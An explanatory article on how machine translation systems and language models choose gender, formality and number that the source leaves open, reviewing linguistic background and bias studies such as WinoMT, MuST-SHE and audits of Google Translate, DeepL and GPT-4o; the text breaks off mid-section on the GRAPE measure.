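# How machine translation systems choose gender, formality and other details that the source text leaves open

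## What must a translation system decide that the source text leaves open?

Machine translation is the automatic conversion of a text (the source) into another language (the target language). Google Translate and DeepL are well-known services, and general chatbots now translate too. The target language often requires a detail that the source does not settle, in which case the source is underspecified. English "doctor" covers men and women, while German has *Arzt* for a man and *Ärztin* for a woman. English uses "you" for a friend, a stranger or a crowd, but French requires a choice between *tu* and *vous*. The system has to choose something, and it usually makes a silent choice, which means it gives one version without indicating that another would have been just as faithful.

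### What languages oblige their speakers to state

The linguist Roman Jakobson gave the classic explanation for this in his 1959 essay *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation*. He argued that languages differ in "what they must convey and not in what they may convey". A missing word is rarely an obstacle, because speakers can always build a phrase, as the Chukchi of Siberia did when they rendered "steel" as "hard iron". Grammar is harder to work around because it requires speakers to specify certain details.

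To translate Jakobson's example "I hired a worker" into Russian, a translator needs to know whether the worker was a man or a woman, because the noun has masculine and feminine forms, and whether the hiring was completed, because the verb has different forms for completed and uncompleted actions. The English speaker had no reason to mention either, and asking about the worker's sex may seem irrelevant or indiscreet.

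Translating the sentence into Russian also loses information. The Russian version doesn't show whether the English was "hired" or "have hired", or "a worker" or "the worker". Jakobson cites the Geneva linguist S. Karcevski, who compared a chain of such translations to a series of bad currency exchanges. Jakobson adds that the loss shrinks as the context grows richer.

Translating from a language with an extra grammatical category is easier than translating into one. Old Russian had a special form for exactly two of something, which an English translator can render as "two brothers". But a translator going from English into a language with such a form needs to know whether there are two brothers or more than two, and "She has brothers" doesn't specify.

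### One English question, eight Spanish ones

Take "Are you tired?" and translate it for a reader in Spain.

| Who is "you"? | Masculine | Feminine |
|---|---|---|
| One person, familiar (*tú*) | ¿Estás cansado? | ¿Estás cansada? |
| One person, polite (*usted*) | ¿Está cansado? | ¿Está cansada? |
| Several people, familiar (*vosotros, vosotras*) | ¿Estáis cansados? | ¿Estáis cansadas? |
| Several people, polite (*ustedes*) | ¿Están cansados? | ¿Están cansadas? |

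Spanish speakers usually drop the pronoun, so the verb ending shows number and politeness, and the adjective ending shows gender and number. The masculine plural also serves for a mixed group. With two options each for number, politeness and gender, there are eight possible sentences, all of them ordinary Spanish, and nothing in the English indicates which one to choose.

The number of versions depends on the target language. Most of Latin America uses *ustedes* for every plural "you", which leaves six versions, not counting the regions that use *vos*. German has three, because the adjective *müde* does not change in this position and polite *Sie* serves for one person or many. The English sentence works perfectly well between English speakers and is underspecified only relative to a particular target language.

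### Which languages force which choice

*Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2021) sorts languages into three groups by how they mark gender. Genderless languages such as Finnish and Turkish mark it only in a few words, mainly for kin and forms of address. Notional gender languages such as English and Danish add gendered pronouns. Grammatical gender languages such as Spanish and Arabic also require articles, adjectives or verbs to agree with the noun. "She is a good friend" has one gendered word in English. The Turkish version, *O iyi bir arkadaş*, has none, and in Spanish the pronoun, article, adjective and noun are all gendered.

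A translator therefore has to add gender whenever the target language marks it in more places than the source does. This can also happen when translating into English. *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, 2025) reports that on 20 February 2025, DeepL and Google Translate translated two Finnish sentences with the neutral pronoun *hän* as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse."

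In *Sex-based and Non-sex-based Gender Systems*, Corbett samples 257 languages and counts 84 with a gender system linked to biological sex, 28 with a gender system based on something else, and 145 with none. Fulfulde, a West African language, has around twenty genders but puts nouns for men and women in the same one, so its grammar does not require a translation system to decide whether a person is male or female, as Spanish grammar can.

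Formality is the obligatory choice between familiar and polite address. Linguists call it the T–V distinction, after the Latin pronouns *tu* and *vos*. Helmbrecht, in *Politeness Distinctions in Pronouns*, looked at the word for "you" in 207 languages:

| Politeness in "you" | Languages |
|---|---|
| No distinction | 136 |
| Two levels | 49 |
| More than two levels | 15 |
| Speakers mostly avoid the pronoun to be polite | 7 |

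The sample over-represents Europe and East and Southeast Asia, where the distinction is common. Helmbrecht estimates that around three quarters of the world's languages lack it. Marathi, spoken in India, has one form of "you" for family and intimates, another for people of higher status, and a third for priests, teachers and very formal occasions. In Japanese, Thai and Burmese, polite speakers use a title or a kinship term instead of a pronoun, so a translator of "you" may need to know the age or rank of the person addressed.

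Even full knowledge of the relationship may not be enough to choose the right pronoun, because communities with similar pronouns use them differently. Helmbrecht reports that a French son-in-law keeps addressing his wife's mother as *vous*, where a German one would say *du*. Two Germans who have agreed on *du* cannot go back to *Sie*. Russians can move between *ty* and *vy* within a conversation, depending on the topic and how they feel about each other at that moment.

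### Ambiguities that the text can settle and those it cannot

Sometimes the missing detail is elsewhere in the text. Michal Měchura's *A taxonomy of bias-causing ambiguities in machine translation* (2022) compares "She is a doctor" with "I am a doctor". A German translator needs to know the doctor's gender in both. The pronoun "she" supplies it in the first sentence, so the ambiguity is resolvable. The ambiguity in the second is unresolvable because nothing in the source allows anyone to infer the doctor's gender.

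(Linguists would often call this underspecification and keep "ambiguity" for something else, a distinction that *Let Me Clarify* (2026) also draws. Translation researchers tend to use "ambiguity" for both.)

Small additions to the English can settle many of these choices. "Are you all tired?" rules out the four singular versions in the Spanish table, and "Are you tired, Sir?" leaves only *¿Está cansado?* A name can also be a clue. *A Challenge Set for French → English Machine Translation* (Isabelle and Kuhn, 2018) includes the French sentence *Mary croyait connaître la vérité*, which has no pronoun where English needs one. The expected translation is "Mary thought she knew the truth", and the only evidence for "she" is the name. Most readers would accept that as enough, but a name is weaker evidence than a pronoun, so it is less clear whether the source text resolves the choice.

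What the source leaves open also depends on how much text is available. A sentence may be ambiguous alone but clear in its paragraph. This matters when reading the research, because 118 of the 133 papers on gender in automatic translation that Savoldi and colleagues reviewed in 2025 worked with single sentences. More text does not always help, however. According to a 2021 survey by Savoldi and colleagues, Daphne du Maurier never gives the gender of the cook in the novel *Rebecca*, so translators into five grammatical gender languages had to make the cook a man or a woman, even with the whole book in front of them.

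Měchura's taxonomy classifies unresolvable ambiguities by the person they concern and the property that is missing. The person may be the speaker, the listener or a "bystander", meaning anyone else the text mentions. The missing property is gender for speakers and bystanders, but may be gender, number or formality for listeners. The taxonomy includes an ambiguity only where the translation expresses a property that the source leaves open, so each language pair needs a separate list for each direction. "I am happy" belongs on the English-to-French list (*heureux* or *heureuse*), and "I wanted it" on the English-to-Czech one, because the Czech past-tense verb shows the speaker's gender.

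One deliberately crowded example has all three kinds of person. The English is "I would like to ask whether this is your new doctor", and the Czech version is *Chtěla bych se zeptat, jestli tohle je tvůj nový lékař*. The verb form *chtěla* makes the speaker a woman. *Tvůj* makes the listener one person on familiar terms with her, and *lékař* makes the doctor a man. Měchura records each as a set of permitted readings followed by the one in the translation:

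- speaker: `sm|sf : sf` (a man or a woman; here a woman)
- listener: `st|sv|p : st` (one person familiarly, one person politely, or several people; here one person familiarly)
- doctor: `sm|sf : sm` (a man or a woman; here a man)

Multiplying these gives twelve possible combinations of readings for one translation. The Spanish versions of "Are you tired?" cover every combination of t or v, s or p, and m or f in the same notation.

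Měchura lists several gaps in the scheme. It cannot handle a dialogue in which "you" refers to different people at different points, or a speaker who says both "I" and "we". It has no third value for gender-neutral forms such as German *Lehrer:in*. It also leaves out word meanings, though these can raise the same problem. To translate "we went for a walk along the river" into French, a translator has to know whether the river flows into the sea (*fleuve*) or into another river (*rivière*).

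Měchura also uses the taxonomy to define bias. A translator that picks one reading of an unresolvable ambiguity makes an "unjustified assumption", and it is biased if it makes some of these assumptions more often than others. The definition is purely technical and covers harmless habits as well as harmful ones. By this definition, a system that chose randomly between *Arzt* and *Ärztin* with equal probability would be unbiased, but it would still misdescribe about half of the doctors who used it. Měchura also assumes that biased translations always come from unresolvable ambiguity. This seems too strong, because Savoldi and colleagues point out in the 2021 survey that systems also get gender wrong when the context supplies it.

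### How a system arrives at one version

Developers train a dedicated translation system on a large collection of texts paired with their translations. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) outlines the usual design, which has two parts. An encoder turns each word or piece of a word in the source into a list of numbers that represents it in context. A decoder then produces the translation piece by piece, basing each piece on the encoder's numbers and the pieces already produced.

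At every step the decoder assigns a probability to each possible next piece. The probability of a whole translation is the product of the steps:

P(translation | source) = P(piece 1 | source) × P(piece 2 | source, piece 1) × …

Suppose a system translating "Are you tired?" into Spanish assigns 60% to *¿Estás* as the opening, and then 70% to *cansado* and 30% to *cansada*. The masculine sentence gets 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%, the feminine one gets 18%, and versions with other verb forms share the remaining 40%. A procedure called decoding then picks one output, often the most probable or close to it, and the user sees only that one. Such probabilities reflect which wordings tended to follow similar sources in the training texts, not any information about the person being addressed. A system's default is the form it produces when nothing in the input determines the choice.

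General language models, the technology behind chatbots, learn to translate differently. Most have only a decoder, which treats the instruction and the source as one stretch of text and continues it. Their training texts are mostly in one language at a time, and they learn translation largely from bilingual passages that happen to be in the data, according to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026). Developers may add paired texts later. For choices such as gender and formality, the practical difference is that a user can describe the situation to a language model in ordinary words.

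The two types now overlap. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, adapts a language model in two ways, one of which turns it into an encoder-decoder translator. A single product can also offer both types. In September 2026 the technology writer 石井 (2026), in *日本！Gemini統合「Google 翻訳」展開拡大【Android】*, reported that Google Translate's Android app in Japan let users switch between an "advanced" mode running on Google's Gemini model and a "classic" one. A test result for Google Translate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the date and, increasingly, the mode.

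Newer methods may produce many versions before they return one. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to generate a pool of candidate translations for each passage. Language models then compared the candidates in pairs and voted for a winner. Such a pool could easily contain both *¿Estás cansado?* and *¿Estás cansada?*, but the reader would still receive only one. In *When the machine asks the human*, an interview with Hesse, Měchura objected to this one-text-in, one-text-out design because it creates "the false impression that there is always one correct translation".

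### What a human translator does in the same position

A human translator can read the rest of the document, and an interpreter can look at the speaker. Either can also ask the client "What do you mean by 'you'?" Měchura considers this what good translators do, and his tool Fairslator shows such questions to users of machine translation. He gives no figures for how often working translators ask, and he grants that people make the same unjustified assumptions as machines. The client may also find the question as indiscreet as Jakobson's English speaker would.

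The remaining option is to reword the sentence to avoid the choice. For the woman with brothers, Jakobson offers "She has either two or more than two brothers", which is accurate, but hardly anyone would say it. There is often a better solution. A Spanish translator can avoid the adjective in "Are you tired?" by writing *¿Sientes cansancio?*, literally "Do you feel tiredness?", though this sounds a little stiff. That removes gender and cuts the eight versions to four, but to choose among *sientes*, *siente*, *sentís* and *sienten*, the translator still needs to know who is being spoken to.

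## Do systems use the gender information that the source gives?

When an ambiguity is resolvable, a translation can be right or wrong. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", "her" refers to the doctor, so a Spanish translation should use *la doctora*, not *el doctor*. The nurse's gender is unresolvable because the sentence doesn't indicate it.

### How WinoMT works

*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced WinoMT, one of the most widely used tests of this ability. It has 3,888 English template sentences like the one about the doctor, each with an occupation and a pronoun that refers to the person who holds it. The pronoun is masculine in about 1,820 sentences, feminine in about as many, and neutral in 240. Most of the gendered sentences form two sets of 1,584 each. In the pro-stereotypical set, the pronoun has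 the gender that is more common in the occupation according to US labour statistics, and in the anti-stereotypical set it has the other gender.

The scoring is automatic:

1. The system under test translates every sentence.
2. A word-alignment program finds the translation of the occupation, for instance by matching "the doctor" with *el doctor*.
3. A morphological analyser, a program that reads grammatical features from word forms, determines the gender of that translation.
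4. The pipeline compares this gender with the gender of the English pronoun.

Researchers then split the resulting accuracy figure by gender and by stereotype. The pipeline needs no human reference translations, so it is fairly easy to extend to other languages, and *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020* (2020) added Czech and Polish. Native speakers who checked samples of the original results agreed with the pipeline 87% of the time and with each other 90% of the time.

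In 2019, Stanovsky and colleagues tested four commercial services and two academic models on up to eight target languages. Google Translate got the gender right in 63.6% of sentences for French, its best language, and 37.7% for Russian, its worst. Every system did better on stereotypical pairings of gender and occupation, and nearly all did better on men than on women. These results are now dated, but they set the agenda for later work.

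A side experiment suggests why. When the researchers put "pretty" before each woman's occupation and "handsome" before each man's, Google's accuracy for Spanish rose from 53.1% to 63.5%. The adjective changed many translations that the pronoun alone had not, even though "pretty" is only loosely associated with women and "her" specifies the gender.

### Scoring sentences in pairs

Ordinary accuracy can overstate how much a system uses pronouns. A system that always wrote masculine forms would score 50% on a test set that is half masculine and half feminine, without using the pronouns at all.

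Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, proposed a stricter score called Minimal Pair Accuracy. They took pairs of WinoMT sentences that differ only in the pronoun, such as "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books" and the same sentence with "he". A pair counts as correct only if the Italian has *la bibliotecaria* in the first case and *il bibliotecario* in the second:

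Minimal Pair Accuracy = pairs with both versions right ÷ all pairs

The always-masculine system now scores zero. A system that tossed a coin for each sentence would score about 25%.

Italian is a useful target language for testing this because it usually drops the subject pronoun. When "because she knows" becomes *perché sa*, the form of "librarian" may be the only remaining indication of gender, and a reader cannot tell if that form is wrong.

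*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, March 2026) applied the score to three language models. Llama 2 is a general-purpose model. TowerBase is Llama 2 trained further on single-language and paired texts. TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning, or training on examples of translation-related instructions and good responses to them. The table also includes the encoder-decoder systems from the 2025 study. All figures are for English to Italian.

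| Model (year of its paper) | Accuracy, all sentences | Masculine | Feminine | Minimal Pair Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | 48.9% | 80.8% | 23.3% | 13.1% |
| TowerBase (2024) | 47.4% | 78.4% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| TowerInstruct (2024) | 58.6% | 72.9% | 52.0% | 36.7% |
| OPUS-MT (2023) | 42.6% | 70.1% | 20.6% | 6.1% |
| NLLB-200 (2022) | 57.0% | 79.6% | 41.8% | 30.2% |
| mBART (2020) | 60.9% | 83.2% | 46.5% | 38.5% |

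Pair scoring lowers TowerInstruct's result from 58.6% to 36.7% and Llama 2's from 48.9% to 13.1%. The higher figures are accuracy over all 3,888 sentences and appear to count all 240 neutral ones as errors, while the pair scores cover only the sentences that form pairs. On those sentences, average accuracy is 62.8% for TowerInstruct and 52.5% for Llama 2, so the drop is slightly larger when both measures use the same sentences.

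By the same arithmetic, Llama 2 got both versions right in 13% of the pairs, exactly one right in about 79%, and neither right in about 8%. The shares for TowerInstruct are about 37%, 52% and 11%. When only one version was right, the Italian gender had usually stayed the same when the English pronoun changed.

In mostly male occupations, Llama 2 got the gender right 90.2% of the time for "he" and 9.9% for "she". In mostly female ones, it was right 70.2% of the time for "he" and 39.5% for "she". So a feminine stereotype made feminine forms more likely, but Llama 2 still tended to write masculine ones. Neither Llama 2 nor TowerBase ever produced *la meccanica* for a female mechanic.

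TowerInstruct did much better than Llama 2 on women, scoring 40.9% in mostly male occupations and 65.4% in mostly female ones. It did worse on men in mostly female occupations, scoring 58.4% to Llama 2's 70.2%. Manna and colleagues describe this as a redistribution rather than a uniform improvement. Still, TowerInstruct's correct pairs divide almost evenly between mostly female and mostly male occupations (50.4% and 49.6%), whereas 73.4% of Llama 2's involve mostly female ones.

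Larger and newer systems did not always do better. The three language models each have 7 billion parameters, the values learned in training. The version of NLLB-200 in the table has 600 million and easily beats two of the language models, and mBART narrowly beats all three.

### What a model writes when the pronoun is neutral

When a translation has the wrong gender, the pronoun may have had too little influence, the model may be strongly biased toward one gender, or both may be true. To measure the bias separately, Manna and colleagues rewrote the WinoMT sentences with "they", as in "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair". Since "they" doesn't specify a gender, neither a masculine nor a feminine translation is wrong. The researchers' Prior Bias measure is the shares of masculine and feminine forms among the translations in which the pipeline detects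 a gender.

| Model | Masculine | Feminine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 85.3% | 14.7% |
| TowerBase | 85.6% | 14.4% |
| TowerInstruct | 75.2% | 24.8% |

The model with the weakest masculine preference also has the highest Minimal Pair Accuracy, but three related models are too few to establish a general rule. The measure excludes translations with no detectable gender, some of which may be deliberately neutral. The next section covers other researchers' tests of gender defaults on many more kinds of sentences without a cue.

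### Looking inside the models

The 2026 study also examined attention, the mechanism by which these models combine information from different words. Each model has 32 layers of 32 attention "heads" each. When the model produces a word, every head assigns a weight to each word before it. The study measured how much weight the English feminine pronoun received while the model was producing the Italian word for the occupation and its article.

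A few attention heads in the middle layers gave the pronoun more weight than other heads did. In one head in layer 15, the average weight on the pronoun was 0.11 in Llama 2, 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. The weight in that head was at most 0.04 when the models were translating the mention of the other person in the sentence, so the head wasn't responding to just any pronoun.

Most of the increase came with TowerBase, but TowerBase was no better than Llama 2 at getting gender right, and only instruction tuning improved that. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the extra translation training made the pronoun easier to detect and that instruction tuning then trained the model to use it.

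This is plausible but far from proven. Attention weights show a correlation, and researchers dispute how well they explain a model's output. The analysis also covers only feminine pronouns in pairs that the model got right (195 per model), so it can't show why the model got other pairs wrong. A causal test would alter the relevant heads and check whether the translation changed.

### Evidence on newer models

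By late 2026, 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 and 2024 are old and small, so their scores shouldn't be treated as estimates for current frontier models. The evidence on frontier models is less direct. The two Minimal Pair studies report a few ChatGPT errors. On 6 March 2025 it translated a male housekeeper as *la governante*, and on 29 September 2025 it made the same kind of error and also translated a female farmer as *il contadino*. These examples show that the error still occurred, but not how often.

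*Do They Understand Them?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet were over 95% accurate on nearly all neopronouns (newly coined pronouns such as "xe"). This suggests the models can track who a pronoun refers to, but the test did not involve translation. Greater attention to a pronoun does not always make translations more accurate. TowerBase gave the pronoun more attention than Llama 2 did but got gender right no more often. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) tested translations by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, but the source sentences, which were about occupations, were in Basque and had no gender cue.

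### What template tests miss

WinoMT checks only one word per sentence, the noun that refers to the person. Stanovsky and colleagues show a Spanish translation in which a female baker is *el panadero* (masculine) and then *ella* ("she") a few words later. WinoMT marks this translation wrong because of the noun, but it would not detect the error if the noun were right and the pronoun wrong.

It also tests only one kind of cue. *FairQE* (2026), a system for judging translation quality, checks for several others, including kinship words, titles and grammatical agreement. Agreement matters most when the source is not English, so *Gender Inflected or Bias Inflicted* (2023) built 704 Hindi sentences in which verbs, adjectives and postpositions (the Hindi counterparts of prepositions) indicate a person's gender.

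The pipeline can't detect the gender of some translations. In the 2026 study these made up 9.4% of Llama 2's output, 10.3% of TowerBase's and 12.8% of TowerInstruct's. WinoMT counts them all as errors. Some are errors, because the model left the person out or wrote nonsense. In others, the alignment program picked the wrong word, or the target language doesn't distinguish the genders there. For example, French and Italian shorten the article to *l'* before a vowel for both genders, and written Hebrew normally uses the same spelling for a male and a female baker.

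A careful translator might choose such a form on purpose, but WinoMT would still mark it wrong. If every undetected case were correct, TowerInstruct's accuracy could be as high as 71.4%. Manna and colleagues note that even this assumption would not change their main conclusions.

### Tests on natural sentences

*MT-GenEval* (Currey, Nădejde and colleagues, 2022) tests translation from English into eight languages, using Wikipedia sentences instead of templates. For one part of the test, annotators took 600 sentences and changed every reference to a woman into a reference to a man, or the reverse. A system gets credit only if it gets both versions right, as in Minimal Pair Accuracy, which came three years later.

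Another part of the test puts the cue in an earlier sentence. "The librarian is then run over by a car" doesn't give the librarian's gender, but the sentence before it uses "he". Professional translators judged the output of three unnamed commercial systems and found the gender correct in 50.5% (Arabic) to 61.3% (Hindi) of cases. The test has equal numbers of men and women, so a system that ignored the earlier sentence and always chose the masculine would get about half right. Context helped when the researchers trained their own models to use it. For German, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 73.6%, and to 77.1% when they added gender-balanced training data.

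Currey and colleagues also found that the rest of the translation could be worse for feminine versions of a sentence. The commercial systems averaged 9.6 points higher on the masculine versions on BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. Wrong gender endings probably explain part of this gap, but a German speaker who checked sentences with large gaps found differences in other words too. One of the researchers' own models translated "I wanted my mother back" as "I took care of my mother", but its translation of the version with "father" was close to the original. In 2026, Murillo and colleagues found that some of the models they tested translated slightly better into Basque when the referent was masculine.

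MT-GenEval, by contrast, can be too lenient when gender is undetected. Its automatic score marks a translation wrong only if it contains a word found solely in the wrong-gender reference. Neutral wording therefore counts as right, but a mistranslation or a wrongly gendered synonym may too. The same output could fail on WinoMT and pass on MT-GenEval, which is a good reason not to compare their percentages directly.

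### When the only cue is a voice

To translate "I was born and brought up in Mumbai" into Italian, a system must choose between *nata e cresciuta* for a woman and *nato e cresciuto* for a man. The English words don't indicate the speaker's gender, but in a recording the speaker's voice may suggest it.

Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues (2020), in *Gender in Danger?*, studied this with MuST-SHE, a test they built from TED talks. In one category, speakers talk about themselves and only their voice gives a clue to their gender. In the other, the clue is a word such as "she" or "mom". The researchers compared a cascade, which transcribes the speech and then translates the text, with a direct system that translates from the audio. They also tested a cascade with a tag stating the speaker's gender. The table shows how often each system produced the right and the wrong form of words that should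 be feminine in Italian. In the remaining cases, the system produced neither form.

| System (2020) | Voice only: right | Voice only: wrong | Cue in words: right | Cue in words: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 15.9% | 34.5% | 48.9% | 15.7% |
| Direct | 26.7% | 27.2% | 40.6% | 20.5% |
| Cascade with tag | 43.0% | 10.4% | 46.9% | 15.5% |

The cascade system transcribed the speech before translating it, which removed the speaker's voice, and it mostly wrote masculine forms. The direct system translated from the audio and benefited somewhat from it, but stating the speaker's gender worked far better.

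Newer direct systems may make less use of the voice. In *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025) compared a 2020 encoder-decoder model with SeamlessM4T (2023) and ZeroSwot (2024), which both use an adapter to connect a speech encoder to a text translation model. Averaged over Spanish, French and Italian, the 2020 model chose the right gender for 79% of women's words and 92% of men's. SeamlessM4T was right for 14% of women's words and 90% of men's, and ZeroSwot for 51% and 75%. Both newer systems still translated better overall than the 2020 model.

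Fucci and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict the speaker's gender from each model's internal data. The classifiers did well on the 2020 model but poorly on the newer ones, especially after the adapter, which converts speech into a form the text model can use. The gender information seems to disappear during that conversion.

Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, studied how the 2020 model uses the speaker's voice. They masked small parts of the recordings to see which ones changed the grammatical gender of the translation. Pitch mattered less than the resonances of the vocal tract, and the most influential word was often "I". This word has no gender in English, but it links the voice to the person whose gender the Italian must show.

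However, a voice does not establish a person's gender. Fucci and colleagues point to transgender people, children and people with vocal impairments, whose voices may lead a system to choose the wrong gender. Both research teams say they do not advocate assigning gender by voice. MuST-SHE has right answers for these sentences only because the speakers had declared their pronouns, and a system translating a stranger's speech doesn't have that information. A higher score may therefore come from more guessing by voice, which is more accurate for most speakers but still wrong for those whose voices don't fit the patterns the system relies on.

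Recent audio models don't reliably use the voice to identify a speaker's gender. *Voice or Stereotype?* (Liu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o-audio and Gemini 2.5, by playing them synthetic male and female voices reading first-person passages on stereotyped topics and asking for the speaker's gender. The topic shifted the answers of all five. The worst model's answer didn't match the voice in 90% of cases when the topic's stereotype clashed with the voice, compared with 2% when the two agreed. The study didn't test translation, but a translation system with the same bias could use feminine forms for a man because he was talking about nurseries.

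## Which gender do systems choose when the source does not say?

Turkish uses one pronoun, *o*, for "he", "she" and "it", so *o bir doktor* can mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor". Google Translate used to give "he is a doctor" for this sentence and "she is a nurse" for *o bir hemşire*, and by early 2018 some critics were calling the service sexist. Google acknowledged the pattern in December 2018.

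When a system refers to a doctor as "he", it may be using masculine forms by default for almost any occupation, or it may be following the stereotype that doctors are men. Translations of other occupations help distinguish these explanations. Masculine forms for librarians or receptionists suggest a masculine default, while feminine forms that appear mainly for nurses and cleaners suggest stereotyping. Most of the systems below show both patterns.

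### From languages without gendered pronouns into English

*Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Prates, Avelar and Lamb, 2018) audited Google Translate in April 2018. It put each of 1,019 job titles from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics into a sentence meaning "he/she is a …" in 12 languages, including Turkish, Hungarian and Chinese, and used the service to translate the sentences into English.

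| Field | "She" | "He" | Neutral pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, technology, engineering, mathematics | 4.2% | 71.6% | 11.2% |
| Legal | 11.9% | 72.6% | 10.7% |
| Healthcare | 23.3% | 49.6% | 15.5% |
| Education | 23.5% | 53.0% | 9.1% |
| All occupations | 11.8% | 58.9% | 15.9% |

(The rows don't add up to 100% because some translations had no pronoun that the researchers could extract.)

The masculine default is visible in every row. The differences between rows also suggest stereotyped choices, since "she" was over five times as common in healthcare as in the technical fields. Results also varied by source language. "He" appeared in 88% of translations from Malay and 57% from Finnish, while translations from Basque mostly used neutral pronouns.

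Some of the feminine results may come from source words that already specify a woman. One of the paper's examples of a gender-neutral sentence is the Hungarian *ő egy ápolónő*, which Google translated as "she's a nurse", but the ending *-nő* means "woman". If other sentences contained words like this, the audit overstated how often Google chose "she" when the source did not specify gender.

*Examining Covert Gender Bias* (Ciora, Iren and Alikhani, 2021) tested four commercial services in April 2021 on Turkish sentences built from 1,617 job titles matched between Turkish and US government lists. All four strongly defaulted to the masculine. The share of "she" was 1.1% for Google, 1.2% for Amazon, 3.8% for Microsoft and 5.1% for Systran. The exceptions followed stereotypes, with nurses, fashion designers and beauticians consistently translated as "she".

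Adding an adjective sometimes changed these feminine choices to masculine ones. The Turkish for "intensive care unit nurse" produced "she", but adding "very bad" produced "He is a very bad intensive care unit nurse". Across the four services, "very bad" turned 38% of the "she" translations into "he", and "very good" turned 13%. Each of the adjectives changed "he" to "she" in less than half a percent of cases.

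Ciora and colleagues also tested sentences that had no occupation but used one of 97 adjectives that Turkish students had associated with men or women. "She" appeared in 6.7% of the translations, and 83% of those contained an adjective associated with women. When the researchers changed "he/she is weak" to the equivalent of "he/she is someone who is weak", 74% of the feminine pronouns became masculine. "Someone" doesn't indicate gender, so this looks like a masculine default overriding a stereotype.

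The same study also found an asymmetry in translations from English into Turkish, which doesn't force a choice of gender. The usual Turkish word for a brother or sister is *kardeş*, "sibling", and a speaker can add a word to specify which. Google translated "My sister is a soccer player" with "female sibling" but "My brother is a soccer player" with plain "sibling". Across all test sentences, the services left gender unmarked for 48% of male subjects and 25% of female ones. They were also more likely to mark a man's gender when the activity was stereotypically feminine. Both soccer translations are correct, so a reader who saw only one would have no reason to notice the asymmetry.

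These figures are old, but the Finnish doctor and nurse that Savoldi and colleagues reported in 2025 were still "he" and "she".

### From English into grammatical gender languages

In *GENDEROUS*, Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025) wrote sentences with no gender cue, such as "The clever assistant finished the work". They used US labour statistics to choose ten mostly female occupations, ten mostly male and ten fairly balanced. They used each occupation without an adjective and with each of 15 adjectives, some of which have feminine or masculine associations. DeepL and Google Translate translated the sentences in February 2025, and the language models GPT-4o (November 2024 version) and EuroLLM 9B translated them in March 2025. People then labelled the gender of each translation.

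GPT-4o, the newer general-purpose model, produced masculine translations more often than the two dedicated services. Averaged over Greek, German and Spanish, 77% of its translations were masculine, compared with 71% for Google Translate and 70% for DeepL. EuroLLM's share was lower, at 66%, partly because the researchers counted its errors separately.

The breakdown by occupation shows both patterns. Sentences about mostly male and balanced occupations came out masculine 87% to 93% of the time, whatever the adjective. The balanced occupations are the clearest evidence of a masculine default, because men and women hold these jobs in similar numbers. Feminine forms were largely confined to mostly female occupations, where the adjectives "shy" and "pleasant" also made a masculine translation less likely. The overall figures imply that roughly a third of the sentences about mostly female occupations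 still came out masculine.

Dutch was the exception. Most Dutch occupational nouns can refer to anyone, and 60% to 75% of the translations were neutral. But this depended on the English wording. When the researchers changed "finished the work" to "finished their work", DeepL, Google Translate and EuroLLM made 63% to 73% of the Dutch sentences masculine, often by translating "their" as *zijn*, "his". GPT-4o made 23% of them masculine.

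GPT-4o could write feminine forms, so inability does not explain its default. When Hackenbuchner and colleagues asked it for every possible gender alternative for the 30 basic sentences, 47% of its Greek translations were masculine and 50% were feminine.

Occupations are a convenient test, but much of the gender in real translations is attached to "I", "you" and "they". *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026) labelled each mention of a person in English sentences from TED talks as masculine, feminine or ambiguous, then checked the Italian translations produced by TowerInstruct-7B (2024) and mBART (2020).

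| Gender given to an ambiguous person | TowerInstruct | mBART |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 215 | 221 |
| Feminine | 35 | 29 |
| Masculine share | 86% | 88% |

These counts show the masculine default but not how much stereotyping there was, because the researchers didn't sort the ambiguous people by occupation or trait. TowerInstruct's share is higher than the 75% that Manna and colleagues measured on occupations with "they", but the two tests differ in too many ways for us to explain the gap.

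When annotating, the researchers treated most names as ambiguous, though many readers would accept a name as a cue to gender. They also counted the masculine plural as masculine even where it is the ordinary Italian form for a mixed group, as in *convinti* ("convinced") for an unspecified "they". A grammarian might not call that a choice of gender. This rule makes sense for measuring how often translations make women invisible, but it probably raises the masculine total.

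One of TowerInstruct's translations gave the same person both genders. For "you're still dry, you're just being nice", it wrote *asciutta* (feminine) for "dry" and *il bravo* (masculine) for "nice". Either gender would have been possible if used for both words.

Systems also tend to choose masculine forms when translating single words. *Identifying Gender Stereotypes and Biases in Automated Translation from English to Italian* (2025) reports that Google Translate gave masculine Italian forms for 91 of 157 gender-neutral English words and feminine forms for 32.

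### How to score a choice with no right answer

Ordinary accuracy can't be used to evaluate this choice, because *l'acteur* and *l'actrice* are equally correct French translations of "actor" when the source doesn't specify the person's gender. One solution is to accept only a neutral translation, as *Translate With Care* (2025) does for some sentences, but this works only when a suitable neutral wording exists.

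Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025), in *Assumed Identities*, argue that no single translation of this kind is biased. The bias lies in the pattern across many translations, as in Měchura's definition. Their measure, GRAPE, compares how often a system uses a gender with a reference share:

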